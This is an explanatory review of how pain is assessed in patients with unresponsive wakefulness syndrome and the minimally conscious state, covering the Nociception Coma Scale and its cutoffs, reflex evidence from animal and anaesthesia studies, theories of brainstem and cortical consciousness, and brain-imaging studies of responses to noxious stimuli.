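The page gives no data to support the threshold of 7. In the 2012 study, the average score after a deliberately noxious press was more than two points lower, so most of the pressed patients would have scored below 7. That threshold was much stricter than the one needed to distinguish a noxious press from a tap.

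The revised scale's cutoff of 4 soon took over the same role. Chatelle and colleagues had noticed that no UWS patient scored above 4. They proposed, as a hypothesis to test with future scans, that higher totals might reflect the integrated brain processing that imaging studies had found in MCS. Within months, Guldenmund, Stender and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Mindsight*, a review from the same Liège group, that a score of 4 or higher "indicates that the patient is likely to feel pain" and that painkillers are then necessary.

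The ROC analysis does not support that statement, because it compared presses with taps and nobody knew whether any of the patients felt pain. Guldenmund and colleagues say a few sentences earlier that nobody can prove that behaviour or brain activity corresponds to an experience of pain. They think the possibility of suffering is reason enough to consider palliative treatment. That is a reasonable argument for treating patients, but it does not depend on a cutoff, since it also applies to a patient who scores 3.

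### The cutoff of 2

In 2018, Chatelle and colleagues tested the cutoff of 4 in a new, larger sample of 85 patients, 57 in MCS and 28 in UWS, at six centres in Europe and the United States. Half of the patients in each group were more than four months past their injury. An examiner with several years' experience watched each patient for a minute, tapped each hand five times, and applied the squeeze and the pencil press from the CRS-R.

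The best cutoff turned out to be 2:

| Patients | Sensitivity at 2 or more | Specificity at 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 85 | 91% | 88% |
| UWS | 79% | 82% |
| MCS | 97% | 91% |
| Traumatic injury | 91% | 94% |
| Lack of oxygen | 84% | 84% |
| Other causes | 96% | 84% |

This time UWS and MCS patients had the same cutoff, although it worked less well in UWS. It also held up, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 89%, in patients with a breathing tube through the neck, according to *Can the NCS-R be used in patients with a tracheostomy?*

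No subscale goes above 3, so a patient can reach the cutoff of 4 only by responding in at least two ways, for example by withdrawing a limb and grimacing. Pulling the hand away is enough on its own to reach the cutoff of 2, and the CRS-R treats that movement as a reflex.

It is unclear why the two studies disagree. The teams applied different noxious stimuli, and the taps were on the shoulders in one study and on the hands in the other. Each team also chose its cutoff from the same patients in whom it measured sensitivity and specificity, which tends to overstate accuracy because the cutoff is fitted to that sample. If the 73% reported in 2012 was actually for a cutoff of "3 or more", the studies were closer than their published cutoffs suggest.

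Another weakness of both studies is that the press is longer, stronger and harder to ignore than the tap, as well as noxious. A long, firm, painless squeeze of the forearm might therefore raise scores too. Chatelle and colleagues call for studies using different kinds of stimulus at several intensities, partly to separate responses to noxious input from responses to anything that grabs attention.

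### What the likelihood ratio measures

One way to express the strength of a positive result is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result in true cases divided by its probability in the others. For the 2018 cutoff, 91% of pressed patients scored 2 or more, and so did 12% of tapped patients (100% minus the specificity of 88%):

0.91 / 0.12 ≈ 7.6

A score of 2 or more is about 7.6 times as likely after a noxious stimulus as after a tap. If a clinician watches a film of a patient's response without seeing the stimulus, and the two stimuli were equally likely, a score of 2 or more raises the probability that the stimulus was noxious from 50% to 88%.

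In practice, clinicians need to know whether a patient has an undetected source of noxious input, such as a missed fracture. Suppose one patient in ten has one, and that moving the injured part affects the score as much as pressing on a fingernail does. If a nurse moved 1,000 patients, 91 of the 100 with a hidden injury would score 2 or more, and so would 108 of the other 900. Most patients scoring 2 or more would have no hidden injury, but the score would still be useful because it raises the probability of one from 10% to 46%, which gives the team a reason to look.

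The figure of 7.6 cannot be applied to felt pain. That would require knowing how likely a score of 2 or more is in pressed patients who feel pain and in those who do not. The study measured neither probability because its methods could not identify which patients felt pain.

Suppose that half of the pressed patients felt pain, and that all of these scored 2 or more. Since 91% of all pressed patients scored 2 or more, 82% of those who felt nothing must have done so too. The likelihood ratio for pain would then be 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2, so a score of 2 or more would be almost no evidence of pain. The ratio could be much higher if nearly every pressed patient felt pain, but that proportion is unknown. A cutoff that nearly every patient reaches after a press is good for detecting presses, but for the same reason it may be poor at distinguishing pressed patients who felt pain from those who did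 not.

In 2018, Chatelle and colleagues similarly called a cutoff "of limited clinical utility for inferring subjective pain experience", because it can pick up responses that are only reflexes. They advised against using any fixed threshold to decide on treatment.

### Items that also decide the diagnosis

Both studies found higher totals in MCS than in UWS, as the 2010 study had. Part of that difference follows from how MCS is defined. The top point for movement requires localisation and the top point for voice requires intelligible words, and either behaviour by definition places a patient in MCS rather than UWS. A correctly diagnosed UWS patient can therefore score at most 7 of the NCS-R's 9 points.

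The studies also did not score the two scales independently. In 2012, the examiners used the same nail press to score the NCS and the motor item of the CRS-R, instead of giving the separate noxious stimulus that the CRS-R requires. A patient who reached for the pressed finger therefore received both the top motor score on the NCS and a diagnosis of MCS for a single movement. In 2018, one examiner, who was not blind to either result, scored each response on both scales, which helps to explain the near-perfect correlation between the two motor subscores.

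The definition explains only part of the difference. UWS patients in 2012 scored 4 or below, although they could have scored up to 7. The two groups also differ on the facial items, which the CRS-R leaves out. In 2018, 18% of UWS patients grimaced after the noxious stimulus, compared with 47% of MCS patients. Crying was rarer, at 4% and 11%. After taps, the groups hardly differed, with 4% and 7% grimacing.

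Breathing tubes may explain a little of this. Of the UWS patients, 64% had a tube that blocks speech, compared with 40% of the MCS patients, and patients with these tubes had lower facial scores. It makes sense that a tube would affect crying, which normally involves sound, but it is harder to see why a tube in the neck would prevent a grimace.

Chatelle and colleagues had predicted that the NCS-R would be more sensitive to nociception than the CRS-R, but their results did not support this. They concede "a certain circularity" in the overlap between the two scales, and doubt that a new scale could remove it, since patients in UWS probably do not react to noxious stimuli in the way that patients in MCS do. They also argue that the link between the scales probably does not come only from the choice of items, because brain studies suggest that how a person processes and experiences pain depends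 on the level of consciousness. If so, scores on any good measure of pain should rise with the level of consciousness.

The reply is plausible, and it would also explain the grimaces. But its support comes from the brain studies, so the higher NCS-R scores in MCS cannot count as independent evidence. The 2018 data also support it less than one might expect. If responsiveness to noxious stimuli rose smoothly with consciousness, MCS patients with higher CRS-R totals should have stronger facial responses. The correlation was only 0.15 within MCS and 0.19 within UWS, neither clearly different from zero. The CRS-R total and the NCS-R motor score had a correlation above 0.6 in both groups, but the motor items are the ones the two scales share. With 57 and 28 patients in the groups, the study could have missed a modest correlation between CRS-R totals and facial responses.

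### Scores before a change of diagnosis

Cortese, Arcuri and colleagues (2021) made use of the scale's link with consciousness. In *Nociceptive Response Is a Possible Marker of Evolution*, they asked whether a rising score is a sign that a patient is about to leave UWS. They examined 43 patients diagnosed with UWS at an institute in Crotone, Italy, once a week for four weeks. Two examiners took turns and did not know the earlier scores. Seventeen patients moved to a diagnosis of MCS.

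A cutoff of 3 on the revised scale best predicted which patients would improve a week later. Of the 17 patients who improved, 14 had reached it the week before, as had 10 of the 26 who did not. Of the patients who scored 3 or more, 58% improved, compared with 16% of those with lower scores.

These figures come from the paper's table of counts and are less impressive than those in its abstract, which gives the cutoff of 3 a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 73%. The abstract's percentages come from a separate statistical model, whose published equation puts a patient's odds of improving above even only at scores of 4 or higher. Sensitivity and predictive value also seem to be swapped in the paper. The model correctly predicted improvement in 8 of the 17 patients who improved, a sensitivity of 47%, while 89% is the share of its positive predictions that were correct (8 of 9).

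The team fitted the model to 28 of the patients and tested it on the other 15, of whom it classified 60% correctly. Predicting that nobody would improve would also have been correct for 60% of the whole sample. Cortese and colleagues mention an earlier study that found no relation between a first NCS-R score and recovery six months later.

Some patients may not have been in UWS to begin with. According to the published scores, three of the 17 had fixated on or followed an object during the CRS-R while their diagnosis was still UWS, and either behaviour is a sign of MCS. Two others had reached for the pressed finger on the NCS the week before their diagnosis changed. None of the 26 patients who stayed in UWS did any of these things. In those five patients, the scales may have detected consciousness that was already present, which would be useful to know but is not a prediction.

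In this study, the original scale predicted improvement better than the revised one. At a cutoff of 5, it correctly identified 13 of the 17 patients who improved and misclassified only 4 of the other 26. Cortese and colleagues attributed this to the visual items, since eye movements towards an object are often among the first signs of awareness. Chatelle and colleagues had removed those items because they did little to distinguish noxious stimuli from others. If the same items help to predict a return of consciousness, a score may predict it well for reasons other than the patient's response to nociception.

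### The cutoffs side by side

The table lists these cutoffs with the comparison behind each one. The percentages for the 2021 study are calculated from its patient counts. Another cutoff, 5 on the revised scale, comes from comparing scores with brain scans taken at rest.

| Cutoff | Scale | Patients | What it separates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | NCS | Not specified | Patients to treat with painkillers from patients not to treat | None given | None given | Le 15e jour |
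| 4 | NCS | 64, UWS and MCS | Press from tap | 46% | 97% | Chatelle and colleagues, 2012 |
| 4 | NCS-R | The same 64 | Press from tap | 73% | 97% | Chatelle and colleagues, 2012 |
| 4 | NCS-R | 37 in MCS | Press from tap | 83% | 95% | Chatelle and colleagues, 2012 |
| 3 | NCS-R | 27 in UWS | Press from tap | 96% | 89% | Chatelle and colleagues, 2012 |
| 2 | NCS-R | 85, UWS and MCS | Squeeze or press from tap | 91% | 88% | Chatelle and colleagues, 2018 |
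| 5 | NCS | 43 in UWS | Patients about to receive a diagnosis of MCS from those who stay in UWS | 76% | 85% | Cortese and colleagues |
| 3 | NCS-R | The same 43 | Patients about to receive a diagnosis of MCS from those who stay in UWS | 82% | 62% | Cortese and colleagues |

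## Which scored responses can occur without experience

How strongly an NCS-R score indicates pain depends partly on how much of the nervous system the scored responses require. The spinal cord can withdraw a hand by itself, so withdrawal alone cannot show that the patient felt the pressure. It also cannot show that the patient felt nothing, since a person who touches a hot pan pulls back by reflex and feels pain as well.

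### Reflexes, automatic responses and purposeful ones

A reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers through existing nerve pathways, without any decision by the person. The knee jerk is a simple example. Other automatic responses, such as scratching, coordinate many muscles and appear goal-directed, but still involve no decision. A person makes a purposeful response for a reason, so the response can change when the reason changes.

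The 19th-century physiologist Friedrich Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres of several dogs and later mixed bitter quinine into their meat. They spat it out every time, whether he coaxed or scolded them. Goltz's own house dog also reacted to the bitterness, grimacing and hesitating when it took a piece of the same meat, but it could override the reaction and swallowed the meat after an encouraging look from Goltz.

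Goltz's comparison concerns control and does not show whether the operated dogs tasted anything unpleasant. The NCS-R does not test control, because the examiner applies pressure and records the response without checking whether the patient could have held still.

The distinction between reflexes and responses influenced by the brain is also less sharp than it once seemed. Withdrawal reflexes run through the spinal cord, but *The Relationship Between Emotion Processing and Flexor Afferent Responses in Upper Limbs* describes evidence that pleasant or unpleasant emotional stimuli can change their strength. The strength of a withdrawal might therefore be a clue to the state of the brain, but the NCS-R does not record that strength.

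### The items one by one

The table gives the lowest part of the nervous system that seems to be enough for each response.

| Response | Points | Lowest level that seems to be enough | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal posturing | Motor 1 | Brainstem | Spastic limbs can look similar |
| Flexion withdrawal | Motor 2 | Spinal cord | Little |
| Localisation | Motor 3 | Cortex, in the usual view of human patients | Frogs can do it without a brain |
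| Groaning or other vocalisation | Verbal 1 or 2 | Brainstem | Little |
| Intelligible words | Verbal 3 | Cortex | Speech can be automatic |
| Oral reflex or startle | Facial 1 | Brainstem | Little |
| Grimace | Facial 2 | Brainstem | Adults may rely on higher regions |
| Cry | Facial 3 | Brainstem | Adults may rely on higher regions |

Withdrawal scores higher than posturing, although the spinal cord can produce a withdrawal and posturing involves the brainstem. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a higher level of the nervous system produced the response.

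On the facial items, a startle scores 1 and a grimace scores 2, but *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* lists grimacing as part of the normal startle reflex, which arises in the lower brainstem. An examiner could therefore give 2 points for a grimace that is only part of a startle. Startle probably explains few of the grimaces in the 2012 study, where the pressure rose gradually, but it could matter when a nurse moves a painful joint without warning.

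Saying intelligible words requires the cortex, but a working speech area does not guarantee awareness. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness during which some people continue activities as complex as automatic speech. They remember nothing afterwards, so it is hard to rule out that they had experiences and forgot them. Doctors have also occasionally heard patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state say single words at random.

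### Finding the painful spot

Localisation matters most for diagnosis because the CRS-R accepts it as a sign of consciousness. According to Merck's clinical manual, pain in the vegetative state usually causes posturing but "no purposeful avoidance". Schiff (2026), in *Vegetative State and Minimally Conscious State*, writes that these patients may have complex reflexes, including involuntary movements in response to noxious stimuli. An examiner who sees a hand move towards a pressed finger has to decide whether the movement is purposeful or a reflex.

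Physiologists argued about the same problem in the 19th century, using frogs. *On Reflex Motions* describes how Volkmann pinched the belly or back of a decapitated frog, which commonly scratched the place with the hind leg on that side. When someone grasped the frog by the chest, it pressed its feet against the hand and tried to free itself. Volkmann concluded that the animal felt the stimulus and chose the best way to escape it.

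A commentator in *Anatomy and Physiology* rejected the inference, arguing that if each segment of the spinal cord could feel and will, a human being would consist of as many individuals as there are pairs of spinal nerves. This argument is good only for someone who finds that conclusion absurd. Jellyfish are a simpler example. One species bends the stalk that carries its mouth to the exact spot on its bell that someone has irritated, and moves the stalk when someone irritates a second spot. Even Merker, who thinks consciousness can exist without a cortex, sees no reason to think that a jellyfish's nerve net gives rise to experience.

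However, frogs and jellyfish are a poor guide to what a human spinal cord can do. The physiologist Charles Sherrington found that dogs with a severed spinal cord scratched in roughly the right direction but almost never reached the exact spot. If precision depends more on the brain in mammals, an accurate reach across the body by a human patient is better evidence of brain involvement than a hand that lands near the examiner. The CRS-R helps by requiring the patient to make contact more than once.

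### Movement after brain death and under anaesthesia

In brain death, the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working, but the spinal cord may survive, so some patients still move. Pressing a toe may make the hip, knee and ankle bend together. Rarely, both arms rise from the bed and cross over the chest, which doctors call the Lazarus sign. These movements are compatible with the diagnosis, but a facial response to pain is not, because the nerve cells that move the face are in the brainstem.

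If a spinal reflex of this kind drew a hand away from a nail press, the NCS-R total would be 2, which meets the 2018 cutoff. Nobody would use the scale this way, since the patient's eyes have to be open, but the example shows that the spinal cord alone can produce a positive result.

Anaesthesia gives similar evidence from living brains. Anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by its minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of subjects do not move in response to a noxious stimulus such as a surgical cut. It was natural to assume that the drug keeps them still by making them unconscious.

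Two research groups tested this in animals in the early 1990s. Ira Rampil and colleagues removed the forebrains of rats and found that the MAC of isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, hardly changed. It also hardly changed after Rampil disconnected the spinal cord from the brain. Joseph Antognini and Kenneth Schwartz gave goats a separate blood supply to the head so they could deliver isoflurane to the brain alone. They then needed about 2.9% isoflurane to stop the goats from moving, compared with 1.2% when the drug reached the whole body.

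The drug therefore seems to prevent movement mainly by acting on the spinal cord, so whether an anaesthetised patient moves during surgery does not reliably show whether they are conscious. The experiments show that movement in response to injury is weak evidence about what is happening in the brain. They do not show that withdrawals in UWS are purely spinal, since those patients have not been anaesthetised and their brains may still influence the cord.

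### Scoring a decerebrate cat

Neither example involves much facial expression or sound. In the classic experiment on those responses, from 1904, Robert Woodworth and Sherrington removed a cat's cerebral hemispheres and part of its thalamus under deep chloroform, then let the anaesthetic wear off. They stimulated the animal strongly, in some experiments by applying an electric current to the sciatic nerve of the leg.

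The cats opened their mouths, drew back their lips, snapped their jaws and turned their heads towards the stimulus. Some snarled, and others made a plaintive sound. The experimenters could easily elicit snarling but never purring. The cats' pupils widened and their blood pressure briefly rose. Sherrington called these reflexes "pseudaffective" because they looked like emotion. The reflexes died away quickly and never amounted to an effective attack or escape.

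Such a cat might score as follows on the NCS-R. Sherrington's later description of the reaction adds that the limb bends, which counts here as a withdrawal.

| Subscale | Response | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Bends the limb, turns its head towards the stimulus | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal | Snarls or makes a plaintive sound | 2 | 2 |
| Facial | Opens its mouth and draws back its lips | 2 | 3 |
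| **Total** | | **6** | **8** |

In the strict score, the head turn ranks below localisation because the CRS-R requires the patient to reach with a limb. In the generous score, it counts as localisation because a cat defends itself with its teeth, and the plaintive sound counts as a cry. No animal or person can score more than 8 without speaking.

Even the strict total of 6 is above every proposed NCS-R cutoff and higher than any UWS patient scored in the 2012 study. The comparison inflates the cat's score, because the tally combines reactions that sometimes appeared singly, and an electric current through a large nerve is a much stronger stimulus than pressure on a fingernail. The scale also wasn't designed for cats. Still, these behaviours would earn a human patient a high score, and they evidently do not need a cortex.

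There is some human evidence that crying can occur without a cerebrum or midbrain. Sternberg and Latzko described infants born without either who cried strongly, puckered their mouths and drew back their heads when something unpleasant happened. Sherrington cautioned that an adult's facial expressions may depend on the region of the thalamus in a way that a newborn's don't. A grimace in an adult with UWS might therefore need more of the brain than a newborn's, though perhaps still not the cortex.

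Summarizing the cat experiments in *Subcortical expressive reflexes and their spinal pathways*, Woodworth concluded that the reactions were "not dependent on the organ of consciousness". This conclusion depends on his assumption that the cortex is that organ. The experiments show which parts of the brain can produce a snarl, but not whether a cat without a cortex feels anything when it snarls.

### Why the Task Force ruled out pain

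Ninety years later, a similar assumption shaped the medical consensus on the vegetative state. The Multi-Society Task Force on PVS (1994), in *Medical aspects of the persistent vegetative state*, a statement drawn up for several American medical societies, described the condition as one of complete unawareness of the self and the environment. (PVS stands for persistent vegetative state.)

The Task Force knew that some of these patients grimace and cry, as a minority of UWS patients did in the 2018 study. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* (Panksepp, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007) quotes its explanation that noxious stimuli can set off "grimace-like or crying-like behavior" through subcortical pathways, and that this behaviour resembles what people do when they consciously feel an emotion. The Task Force nevertheless concluded that the patients feel no pain, reasoning that they are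 unconscious by definition and that conscious pain arises in the cortex.

The argument from the definition is weak. The Task Force's diagnostic criteria require "no evidence" of awareness, but Howsepian points out in *The 1994 Multi-Society Task Force consensus statement on the persistent vegetative statement* that a patient can be conscious without giving any evidence of it. He suggests that a patient who can no longer carry out intended movements or recognise things, and who is also in a drowsy kind of delirium, might meet the behavioural criteria while having a confused but real experience. *The permanent vegetative state* similarly objects that doctors included the lack of consciousness in the condition's definition from the start. The newer name, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, avoids this assumption, so the diagnosis does not establish whether a patient can feel pain.

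The argument from the cortex is more serious. It needs three premises:

1. Subcortical pathways can produce grimaces and cries.
2. Conscious pain requires a working cortex.
3. In the vegetative state, the cortex does not work well enough to produce it.

The evidence from cats and infants supports the first premise. On its own, that premise only weakens the evidence for pain, because it offers another explanation for the grimace. The Task Force needed the other two premises to conclude that pain is absent. The second is a general claim about consciousness, and some neuroscientists reject it. The third has to be checked in each patient, for example by recording how the cortex responds to a noxious stimulus.

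### The case for feeling in the brainstem

Merker thinks the central mechanism of consciousness lies in the upper brainstem, in a system that runs from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon, the region that includes the thalamus. In his account, the cortex supplies much of what people are conscious of, and this system brings this content together to guide action and makes experience possible.

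Part of his evidence comes from epilepsy surgery. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper summarised 750 operations in which surgeons removed areas of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patient. Even large removals did not interrupt consciousness. But these patients all kept a good deal of cortex, so the operations suggest that consciousness does not depend on any one of the removed areas, and do not show whether a person could be conscious without any cortex.

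Damage to the upper brainstem has the opposite effect. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, a later defence of the brainstem view, argues that consciousness must originate there because even restricted damage abolishes it. But the brainstem also keeps the cortex active. Merker's own diagram sets out four theories of how the two might interact, including some in which the cortex does all the integrating. The cortex needs this activation in all four, so all four would predict the effect of brainstem damage.

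Children with hydranencephaly lose most of their cortex before birth, often through a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. Merker joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 messages, and spent a week with five of the children, aged from 10 months to 5 years. The children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried at appropriate moments. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked switches to start a toy. Shewmon and colleagues had earlier assessed four such children and judged all of them conscious by ordinary neurological criteria.

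The children's behavior is much better evidence of experience than a cat's snarling, because they show pleasure as well as distress and seem to learn. Caution is still needed because most of them keep some cortex, although Merker notes that these remnants are often damaged or cut off from the thalamus. He also relied heavily on parents, who know their children best but have a strong motive to see them as conscious.

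The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini was among those who replied to Merker. A related post on the Brains blog, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, accepts that the children are awake, respond to their surroundings and express preferences, but argues that it is hard to tell whether they feel anything, since they cannot report it. The post proposes checking whether their sleep has phases that differ in the way that REM sleep, in which people often dream, differs from other sleep. Such phases would be some evidence of experience. *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* reproduces a letter to Piccinini from a woman who had raised such a child to the age of four, in which she told him that he had ignored reality.

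A sleep test would not settle the matter for UWS. Panksepp and colleagues cite one study of patients in the vegetative state that found no electrical signs of REM sleep, and others that found the rapid eye movements and muscle twitches typical of it. The evidence linking REM sleep to dreaming also comes mainly from people who have a cortex and can describe their dreams. Brainstem circuits might produce the same eye movements without a dream.

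### From children to adults with UWS

Even if children with hydranencephaly are conscious, an adult who loses the use of the cortex may not be, because the child's brain has developed without it. Mind Matters (2026), an advocacy site that opposes cortical theories of consciousness, reports that the Yale neuroscientist Steven Novella attributes much of what these children can do to plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Merker thinks plasticity isn't needed to explain it, because the upper brainstem already performs these functions in every mammal.

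Losing the cortex early in life has different effects from losing it in adulthood, however. Panksepp and colleagues report that rats that lose their cortex very young play and behave much like other rats, but they accept that an adult human who lost the whole cortex would typically enter a vegetative state. Merker accepts this too, and explains that massive cortical damage in an adult also disrupts the brainstem systems that used to receive signals from the cortex. Under his theory, a UWS patient could therefore be unconscious even when the brainstem looks intact on a scan.

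Panksepp and colleagues distinguish cognitive consciousness, which includes knowing that one is in pain, from affective consciousness, which is feeling it. In their view, the Task Force considered only the first. They argue that raw feelings come from evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain, which the injuries behind the vegetative state usually damage less than the cortex and thalamus. When researchers stimulate these regions electrically, animals show fear or rage and will work to switch the current off. These responses take the least current in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain.

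Animals switch the current off, which is good evidence that they find the stimulation unpleasant. It is weaker evidence about where the unpleasantness arises, because an animal with a cortex may need it to feel what the midbrain has set off. To answer that objection, researchers would have to show that animals without a cortex also learn to avoid the current. Such learning would not prove that the animals feel anything, but it would be stronger evidence than a snarl. Panksepp and colleagues call for studies of emotional learning in vegetative patients. They think it highly probable that these patients retain some feeling, but ask doctors to accept only that it is possible.

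In 2026, Contrada and colleagues took a position closer to the Task Force's. They attribute responses on the original NCS to spinal cord and brainstem reflexes, with possible activity in the thalamus and emotional circuits, and think the scale does little to distinguish reflexes from responses that involve the cortex. Like them, Merker ties conscious experience to integration, but he places the decisive step in the upper brainstem rather than in large brain networks. Measuring how well cortical networks communicate would therefore not settle their disagreement.

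None of these accounts of consciousness places feeling in the spinal cord, so under all of them withdrawal alone is weak evidence of pain, even though it can reach the cutoff score of 2. The accounts differ most over grimaces and cries. If Panksepp and colleagues are right, the midbrain circuits that help to produce a cry may also produce the feeling it seems to express, and a decerebrate cat that scores 6 might be in pain. The cat's case is less certain under Merker's theory, because the operation removes part of the system he thinks consciousness depends on. If conscious pain needs a working cortex, the cat feels none, and whether a UWS patient with the same score feels pain depends on what the patient's cortex can still do.

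## Brain responses to painful stimulation

Researchers have given patients electric shocks or laser pulses while recording their brain activity, to find out what the cortex can still do. Scans and EEG recordings do not require the patient to move, so they could in principle detect pain in someone who scores 0 on the NCS-R.

Most of this research looks at the "pain matrix", which researchers commonly divide into a sensory part and an affective part. The sensory part includes the primary and secondary somatosensory cortices and the posterior insula. The affective part is linked to unpleasantness and includes the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

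### An isolated response and a connected one

Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues (2002), in *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state*, scanned 15 unsedated patients with UWS and 15 healthy volunteers. They stimulated the median nerve of the arm with an electric current that the volunteers called highly unpleasant or painful. Positron emission tomography (PET) with radioactive water showed where blood flow rose compared with rest, a sign that nerve cells there were more active.

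The patients' overall brain metabolism was only 40% of normal, but the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex still responded in all 15. The secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula, the posterior parietal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex did not respond in any of them. The team also measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together. The primary somatosensory cortex was disconnected from the areas that normally process its signals further, so the noxious signal seemed to reach the cortex without spreading to those areas.

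Six years later, the same group repeated the procedure with five patients in MCS and compared them with 15 healthy volunteers and the 15 UWS patients from the earlier study (Boly, Faymonville and colleagues, 2008, *Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation*). In the MCS patients, the response spread to the secondary somatosensory cortex or insula, the anterior cingulate cortex, and parietal and prefrontal areas. All these areas responded more strongly than in UWS, and the primary somatosensory cortex was still connected to the parietal and prefrontal areas. The UWS patients received the strongest current on average (14.2 milliamps, compared with 8.6 in MCS and 7.4 in the volunteers), so a weaker stimulus cannot explain their narrow response.

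Boly and colleagues concluded that the MCS patients probably perceived the stimulus consciously and may have found it unpleasant. They found no area that responded significantly less in MCS than in the healthy volunteers. However, the study included only five MCS patients, so it could easily have missed a difference. The response in MCS also covered only about a third of the volume it covered in the volunteers (1,471 voxels compared with 4,395; voxels are the small cubes that make up a scan).

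The sharp contrast with UWS may also not hold for every patient. The 2002 paper describes what happened in "each and every" patient, but Boly and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of PET cannot reliably map one person's response, and that some UWS patients may have had a wide response and some MCS patients may not have.

As a group, the five MCS patients had a wide cortical response to a noxious stimulus, but their movements gave little indication of it. On the motor subscale of the Nociception Coma Scale, two would have scored 2 for withdrawing the limb and three would have scored 1 for showing only abnormal posturing. None localised the stimulus. Their diagnosis rested on other behaviour, such as following a relative with the eyes, smiling at something relevant or sticking out the tongue on command.

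### Wider responses in UWS

A German team had already found a less isolated response in UWS. In *Activation of a residual cortical network during painful stimulation*, Kassubek, Juengling and colleagues (2003) used PET and electrical stimulation in seven patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen between three months and four years earlier. Although the patients' brains had shrunk to varying degrees, the stimulus activated the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex, the posterior insula and the cingulate cortex. Their heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure also rose markedly.

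The review *Pain in Persons with Disorders of Consciousness* suggests that the two UWS studies disagree because the Belgian patients had been injured much more recently, on average about five weeks before the scan. Perhaps the cortex recovers some of its response with time. Kassubek and colleagues also searched small volumes around the places where they expected activity, which makes a weak response easier to detect. The review describes the activity they found as associated with conscious pain perception, but Kassubek and colleagues concluded only that "a residual pain-related cerebral network remains active".

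The largest of these studies used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen and can map brain activity in individual patients. Markl, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, examined 30 UWS patients, none with a traumatic injury, and 15 healthy volunteers. They applied one electric pulse per second to the left index finger for a minute, paused for a minute, and repeated this twice. The volunteers rated the pain at just under 4 out of 10.

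Sixteen of the 30 patients responded in at least one region of interest, and the other 14 showed no response. Nine of the 16 responded in the affective part of the pain matrix, and eight of those nine also responded in a sensory region. The table compares these results with those of the PET studies. Its last two columns show the number of individual patients, taken from the paper's patient-by-patient results.

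| Region | UWS, 2002 (15 patients) | UWS, 2003 (7) | MCS, 2008 (5) | UWS, 2013 (30) | Healthy, 2013 (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 11 |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex or posterior insula | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 15 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | No | Yes (cingulate) | Yes | 5 | 6 |

The 2013 results make time since injury a less convincing explanation. All four patients scanned within three months of injury showed a sensory response, compared with 11 of the other 26. If the response widened with time, patients scanned later should have shown it more often, but four patients are too few to settle the question.

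The figure of 50% with a "sensory" response also needs careful interpretation, because Markl and colleagues counted the cerebellum as a sensory region, although they say it does not belong to the pain matrix. In eight of the 15 patients with a sensory response, it was the only sensory region that responded. Some of the responses may also be false positives. The team tested seven regions in each patient, and if they allowed a 5% error rate for each region separately, about 30% of patients without any real response (1 − 0.95⁷), or nine out of 30, would still show one by chance. The responses of the six patients with a single active region are the most doubtful. Several others responded in three or four regions, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

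In seven of the nine patients with affective responses, the scan detected no activity in the thalamus or the primary somatosensory cortex. A signal from the finger has to pass through the thalamus to reach the cortex, so the scan probably missed some activity. The lack of a detected response in such a scan is therefore weak evidence that the brain did not respond.

### More movement, less activity

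Markl and colleagues also compared the scans with the patients' motor scores on the CRS-R, which uses the same levels as the motor item of the Nociception Coma Scale. Patients who pulled away from a noxious stimulus had less activity in the pain matrix, contrary to what one might expect. The correlation between the motor score and the number of active regions was −0.60.

Only three of the ten patients who withdrew the limb had any active region, compared with 13 of the 16 who only postured or did not move. The two patients who scored 0 for movement had four active regions each, more than anyone else in the group.

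Markl and colleagues explain that the pathways for sensing a stimulus and moving in response can be damaged separately. That would account for a missing correlation, but not for a strong negative one. Patients who jerk when they receive a shock may also move their heads, which blurs the scan and could hide their brain activity. Or an intact cortex may dampen withdrawal reflexes that a damaged cortex does not. Whatever the reason, ranking these patients by motor score would have put most of those with a cortical response at the bottom.

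### Laser pulses and EEG

An electric current excites touch fibres as well as nociceptors. A brief pulse of laser heat on the skin excites nociceptors more selectively, and EEG records the brain's response. The largest part of the response is a negative wave followed by a positive one. These waves are strongest at the top of the head and, in healthy people, peak 200 to 350 milliseconds after a pulse to the hand.

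de Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, tested five UWS patients, four patients in or emerging from MCS, and 11 healthy volunteers. Every ten seconds or so they delivered either a laser pulse to the hand, a harmless electric pulse, a tone or a flash of a checkerboard pattern. The volunteers rated the laser between 5 and 7 out of 10 for pain.

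All nine patients had a brain response to the laser, though it was delayed in those with UWS. Responses to the other three stimuli were inconsistent, and only the patient emerging from MCS responded to all of them. De Tommaso and colleagues suggest that a badly damaged brain reserves its remaining capacity for stimuli that may be dangerous. But the laser was the only painful stimulus of the four, so it may have evoked a response in every patient simply because it was the most intense.

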